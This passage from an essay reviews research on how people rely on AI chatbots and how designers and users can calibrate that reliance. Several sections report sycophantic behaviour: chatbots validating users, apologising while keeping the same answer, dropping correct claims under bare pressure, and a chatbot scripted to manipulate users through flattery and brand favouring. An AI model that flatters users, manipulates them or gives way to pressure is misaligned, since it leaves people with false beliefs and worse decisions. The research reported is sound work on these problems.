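| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

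Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

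In the second experiment, participants trusted the reply more when they believed a human had written it, but its verdict influenced them about as much when they believed an AI had. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

These comparisons have no neutral condition. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences therefore combine the effects of approval and condemnation. Each chatbot was also to take the same side whatever the user had done, so its verdict gave no information about who was right, but people's opinions still shifted with it. Some of the 800 participants were presumably in the right, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the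 misleading one. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, because outside readers had already judged who was at fault.

### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. This is the trial whose messages Cheng and colleagues searched for oracle use. One group had no chatbot. People in the other groups were each meant to have 12 conversations with an affirming, challenging or neutral chatbot, mostly about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone.

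The affirming chatbot differed detectably from the neutral one on only one of the four main outcomes chosen in advance. People normally preferred to take personal questions to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the affirming chatbot. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot. The trial found no detectable effect on intellectual humility, on how well people felt others understood them, or on whether they rated themselves as better than average. Users of the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not detectably more than users of the neutral one.

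In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one, and they were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. The replies that condemned the user may therefore explain much of the large effects in the quarrel experiments. The two sets of results are still compatible, because someone can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

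The affirming chatbot also lowered users' satisfaction with their real-world interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group), although they spent about as much time with others. This is a small difference on a secondary measure. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot makes people feel almost as well understood as their friends do, the friends compare less well.

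Another of their experiments is more relevant to reasoning. After one conversation with an affirming chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. If the engineer reacts this way, she may never have the conversation in which her sister asks who will look after their father.

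### Giving way to an argument or to pressure

A chatbot should change its answer in response to a good objection, but not to pressure alone. Suppose it tells the engineer that she will spend 325 days abroad, five fewer than she needs, because it has counted a week in Spain as time at home. If she points out that Spain is also a foreign country, it should correct the total to 332. But if the total was right and she just insists that it is wrong, the chatbot should keep it.

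Alnasser and colleagues challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections such as "That's completely false", offering no argument or evidence. They objected whether or not the answer was right, and about 96 per cent of the factual answers were correct, so a model that withdrew a factual answer was nearly always yielding to pressure. Across all 32,340 replies, which also covered explanations and advice, models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of cases, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different claim in fewer than 2 per cent.

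Agreement or an apology from the models did not reliably mean that they had changed their answer. They validated the user in 85 per cent of replies and apologised in a third, but 59 per cent of the apologies came with an unchanged claim. When a user questioned the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model agreed that the user was right, apologised for its error and repeated the same date. The models apologised in 23 per cent of replies to mild objections and 42 per cent of replies to strong ones. A user who receives an apology should therefore compare the new answer with the old one before assuming that the model has corrected a mistake.

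Models varied widely in how often they dropped their claims, and the differences did not follow capability. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers put in their most capable group, kept its claims much less often than average, while a small Qwen model kept them much more often. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe the chatbots people use now.

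Naveed and Fain applied pressure for longer, having a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong or different answer. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With no special instructions, the model's final answer was right 59.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 81.9 per cent when they told it to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and fell to 8.7 per cent when they told it to put agreement first. All the versions scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the instructions seem to have changed how readily the model gave way, not its general knowledge.

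A good score on these tests doesn't show that a model responds well to arguments, because a model that never changed its answers would also score well if its first answers were mostly right. A fuller test would include cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user offers a sound correction, and would reward the model for accepting it. Research by Atwell and colleagues, which Batista and Griffiths describe, comes closer by comparing how models revise their judgments with what rational updating would require. It found that models move too far towards the user's belief.

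### What high ratings reveal

People may like a chatbot less when it maintains its position. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of their versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people rated the version told to judge claims on their merits 0.78 points lower for respect than the default version, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the final emails did not detectably differ in quality between versions.

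The researchers measured accuracy on one task and ratings on another, so this doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions that changed how often the less popular version disagreed may also have made it sound brusque. But anyone who chose between the two versions by asking users which they trusted would have picked the one that gave in more easily.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related pattern in real conversations. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could disempower users, either because they might leave users with false beliefs or because users were handing over moral judgments or important personal decisions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, usually because Claude validated what the user already thought. About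 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For every kind of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's decisions or judgments against their own values. These latter users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted and realising that "it wasn't me".

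This is probably because people lower their ratings only for harm they notice. Someone an AI has convinced of a conspiracy theory thinks it helped them see the truth. A high rating is evidence of trustworthiness only if a worse answer would have been rated lower, and users often don't give a lower rating to an answer that left them with a false belief they still hold. Ratings are more useful for faults that soon become obvious, such as a program that crashes. Asking users to rate the answer again a month later would catch some of the other faults.

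The figures are limited evidence of what users want, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

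### Support, and objection by habit

Sometimes a person needs support. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes agreeable feedback as a source of short-term emotional support but warns of overconfidence and dependence later. Sharma and colleagues hold that in an acute crisis, a person's immediate safety should come before their independence of judgment. They add that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself.

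People seem to partly understand what an agreeable chatbot offers them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

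A chatbot can comfort the engineer without endorsing her plan, by acknowledging that it is hard to move away from an ageing father. In the first quarrel experiment, the chatbot's verdict had a large effect on whether people thought they were in the right, but a warm tone had no detectable effect.

She would also gain little from a chatbot that objects by habit. Suppose it endorses only 15 per cent of right views and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of her 1,000 views, it would object to 510 of the 600 right ones and 380 of the 400 wrong ones, so an objection should lower her confidence only from 60 to 57 per cent. She would learn nothing from a chatbot that objected to everything or from one that agreed with everything.

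If she asked the chatbot to argue against the move, its objections aren't evidence either. But its reasons can still be useful when she can check them, such as a warning that her husband's professional licence may not be valid in Portugal.

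## Methods for bringing reliance into line with reliability

Asking a chatbot to argue against a plan is one way to use it more carefully. Researchers have tested many others. Some methods act before people see the AI's answer, some change the answer or help people check it afterwards, and some change the model. A good method leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Many methods make people follow the AI less often in general, so they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

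### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a program so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by making them answer before they see it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that this order is meant to counter anchoring, in which people who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to be swayed by it.

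In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some versions showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing versions made people answer first, made them wait 30 seconds, or showed the suggestion only when they clicked a button.

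When the AI was wrong, people chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 48 per cent with forcing. They chose the right one 8 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 27 per cent with forcing, compared with 49 per cent for people who had no AI. The three forcing versions did not detectably differ.

Across all questions, however, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, but it fits the interpretation in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the preprint of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, that forcing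 also reduced reliance on correct advice. Forcing seems to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. Either group would have scored higher, at 75 per cent, by always copying the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this is thin. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's rate of finding the right ingredient from 8 to 29 per cent, and everyone else's from 9 to 26. The groups differed only on the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. People who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while everyone else's rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. A more practical problem is that on questions the AI got wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

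Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a 373-person experiment in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether partial explanations would make people think harder about shortest paths and spelling mistakes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

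The kind of question people answer before reviewing AI output also affects how much they overrely on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, and others answered both kinds or none. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work more mentally demanding. Combining the two kinds brought no further benefit. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, so choosing by user preference would have favored the less effective kind.

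*Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent studies and concludes that engaging with advice helps people but has a downside, and that researchers have paid too little attention to realistic decisions. For example, someone who enjoys a 15-minute puzzle about meals may not tolerate a 30-second wait before every answer at work.

### Doubt built into the answer

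An AI's answer can also include a warning that it may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with an answer. Their 400 participants each worked on two logic problems from the law school entrance exam and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic problems was right about half the time, because the researchers chose it at random from right and wrong versions.

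One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with red and pink marking the words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic problems when it differed from their first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
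|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio reported by Bo and colleagues | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The ratio divides the first rate by the second, so a higher number means people were better at telling good advice from bad. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given the number of comparisons. Highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. None of the three methods detectably changed how many problems people solved.

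Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, exactly one of them is right each time, and people follow advice at the rates in the table. If the AI is right on 50, highlighting makes the person lose 7 right answers (0.14 × 50) and avoid 9 wrong ones (0.18 × 50). If the AI is right on 90, the person loses 12.6 right answers and avoids 1.8 wrong ones. The losses and gains are equal when the AI is right on about 56. A method that looks harmless in an experiment where half the advice is wrong could therefore make people worse off with a more accurate AI. The real loss might be smaller, because people would probably learn to follow an accurate AI more often.

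In the jar task, no method made people better at telling good advice from bad. The implicit version left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves to learn the AI's estimate. With this version, the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85 to 57. Many may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

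A disclaimer attached to every answer could, surprisingly, help people tell good advice from bad, perhaps because it sent them back to the problem, where they could test the argument themselves. If so, it would help much less with a fact that can't be worked out by reasoning, and the notice about a chatbot's unknown data sources, described earlier, had no detectable effect on readers' trust. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

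On the logic problems, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one. The disclaimer helped a little here too, as people who saw it gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice. Highlighted advice got the worst ratings. People found it less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and said it gave them less confidence.

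A model can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research that found phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can reduce reliance on a model's answers.

### Withheld advice and timely warnings

An AI can decline to answer instead of hedging. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, first alone and then with a chance to change their minds. For some participants, the AI gave advice every time. For the others, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions, and the researchers had told this group that it would give advice only when its input seemed beneficial. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured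 how often people switched to the AI's choice.

An AI that sometimes withheld its recommendation raised acceptance of its advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, though this could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who are confident in their own judgment tire of weighing it against the AI's, so they are more open to each recommendation when there are fewer of them.

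The AI's advice was always sound, so the rise in acceptance looks like a reduction in underreliance. However, each question had two equally good options, and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already chosen the other. Accepting that advice made the decision no better or worse. An exploratory analysis suggests that the self-rated experts also accepted more of the advice that would have improved their decisions. The AI stayed silent at random, so people became more receptive without any evidence that it could judge when to give advice. A system that stayed silent for no good reason might therefore make people more receptive to bad advice too.

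*AI Watchdog* tested warnings from a separate program that monitors a conversation for manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them. Without warnings, they went along with 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the rate was 63.0 per cent, not detectably different from the rate with no warnings or with warnings alone. Briefing people beforehand had no detectable effect.

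With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from the written responses or the briefing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured only how people responded to manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may also have made people reject good advice.

The warnings changed people's behaviour without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Four-fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, concludes the opposite from the experiment by Bo and colleagues: that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the warnings that changed behaviour appeared only when the program detected manipulation.

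### Checking afterwards

In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Liao and Sundar, people were more careful when they were paid for accuracy or had a button for checking the evidence. The same review describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contradicted themselves. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, concludes from this result that people need something in the answer that they can check.

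This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding about random links, because a link can help readers who open it and falsely reassure those who don't.

People can also review how they use AI. Two-thirds of the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues expressed surprise at the charts of how often they had asked for a verdict. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Of the 19 who wanted to cut back, 16 planned to change how they make decisions, for example by trusting their instincts more, and three planned to change how they question the AI.

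The researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone changed. The charts also counted requests without grading the replies, so they could prompt someone to stop asking questions that the AI answers well. A record of which kinds of answers turned out to be wrong would be more useful for adjusting reliance, though such a record is hard to keep for personal decisions.

### Changing how the model replies

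Cheng and colleagues also tried to make models give fewer "oracular" replies, which supply an interpretation, a decision or a script. If a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", a reply that recommends doing one is oracular, whether or not it offers evidence. A reply that describes PhD programmes or encourages the user to reflect is not oracular, even if it is just as warm and informative.

The first method was to add a sentence about the user's goal to each prompt. Telling models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone made oracular replies less common in all seven models tested, and telling them the user wanted a fast answer made such replies more common. In another version, the model chose the user's goal itself. The three commercial models chose a fast answer 47 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent for the four smaller open models. A general instruction to consider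 the user's long-term goals did not work.

The second method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. In each of 6,821 training examples, the original reply was oracular and the preferred one left the judgment to the user. This reduced oracular replies about as much as prompting did, but the researchers could test it only on the open models. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the preferred replies and judged the results, which could make the method look more effective than it was, although two human annotators agreed substantially with Gemini's judgments.

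With both methods, the models that became least oracular also received the lowest quality scores from a program trained to rate replies. The scoring may be partly at fault, because the retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which such programs tend to rate as less helpful. In a test with 198 people, those asked to pick the reply they preferred chose the retrained model's reply 46 per cent of the time. Those asked to imagine that they wanted to develop their own interpretation chose it 53.1 per cent of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance.

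Cheng and colleagues did not observe any change in what users asked or decided, so it is unknown whether less oracular replies reduce overreliance or whether they also withhold good advice. The jar experiment is a reason for caution, because people who had to work out the AI's conclusion themselves often ignored it, even when it would have helped them.

### A framework from a vendor

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* puts this research into practice for teams building products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a database or web search.

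A team first assesses the risk by asking what mistakes the AI makes, how often, and how easily users could notice them. It then considers what harm those mistakes could do and which users are most likely to miss them, such as people new to their jobs. Microsoft suggests imagining the headline if things went wrong, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data."

The team then designs the product around three goals. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived these goals in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* from barriers they had seen in several studies. The first is to give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, for example through disclaimers and introductory screens. The second is to show users when to verify an answer, such as by highlighting doubtful passages or asking for confirmation. The third is to make verification easy, with sources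 and explanations that people can find and use.

Microsoft sells AI products, and it presents overreliance partly as a commercial problem because it can lead customers to abandon those products. It acknowledges that many remedies can backfire and that the mere presence of sources can raise trust, and it advises teams to test every remedy with users. But it suggests satisfaction as one measure for those tests, which could mislead a team, since people in the meal experiment handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked least. The framework aims for appropriate reliance, but its risk assessment covers only overreliance, so a team could follow it closely and not notice that users had begun to reject good answers.

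### Using AI as a source

The framework is mostly for designers, but users can apply some of its ideas. When the engineer asks which rule governs her foreign salary, she should first consider how much a mistake would cost and how often chatbots get this kind of question wrong. Under the checking rule, she should read the official page, because $5,000 is at stake and she can find the page in a few minutes. This advice is inferred from arithmetic and hasn't been shown by experiment to help. Experiments show that people often check from habit, but they don't show that people who follow the rule do better.

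Then she should open the page the chatbot cites. This step has some experimental support. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, and they accepted far more right verdicts than wrong ones when the evidence was one click away. She also has to check that the page answers her question, which is whether she can exclude her salary from US tax. If the chatbot cites the OECD's model treaty for its 183-day rule, she will find "183 days" there and may feel reassured, but finding the number isn't enough to answer that question.

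### Using AI as a reasoning partner

Before asking the chatbot about the decision itself, she should write down which way she leans, how sure she is, and what she knows that the chatbot doesn't, such as that her father has started to forget appointments. The meal experiment supports forming a view first, although the hiring experiment suggests that this may not be enough. Writing down what the chatbot doesn't know might make her less likely to neglect it, but this is an inference.

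She should then tell the chatbot the facts without saying at first which way she leans. This advice is also an inference, from the experiment in which a chatbot that knew people's guesses gave them examples that seemed to confirm those guesses. She can reveal her view later, when she wants help finding mistakes in it. She can also say that she wants to work the matter out herself. Cheng and colleagues' results support saying this as a way to get fewer verdicts, but they don't yet show that it leads to better decisions.

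Next she should ask for the strongest objection to the move and then, in a separate conversation, the strongest objection to staying. The closest experimental support comes from two lines of research. Ghosh and colleagues studied questions about assumptions, and *Is That Clear?* describes research in which questions that prompted people to reason helped them recognise flawed claims. In those studies the program questioned the user, so we are partly inferring that it helps when the user questions the program.

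Lumbroso also proposes that an AI agent state, for every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. If the chatbot recommends Lisbon, the engineer can ask what would make it recommend staying. Suppose it answers that she should stay if her husband couldn't work in Lisbon. She can start a new conversation, change that one fact, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the chatbot's stated condition is a poor guide to its advice. Lumbroso supports the proposal with illustrations from software projects rather than experiments, so this step is inference too.

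She should do the final weighing herself, because only she can decide how much a promotion is worth compared with time with her father. This advice is based more on the kind of question she faces than on experimental evidence. It helps if she returns to her notes and marks what has changed. If she has become more confident without a new fact or argument, that is a warning sign. If her decision depends on something the chatbot told her, such as whether her husband's licence is valid in Portugal, she should look up the rule before she resigns.
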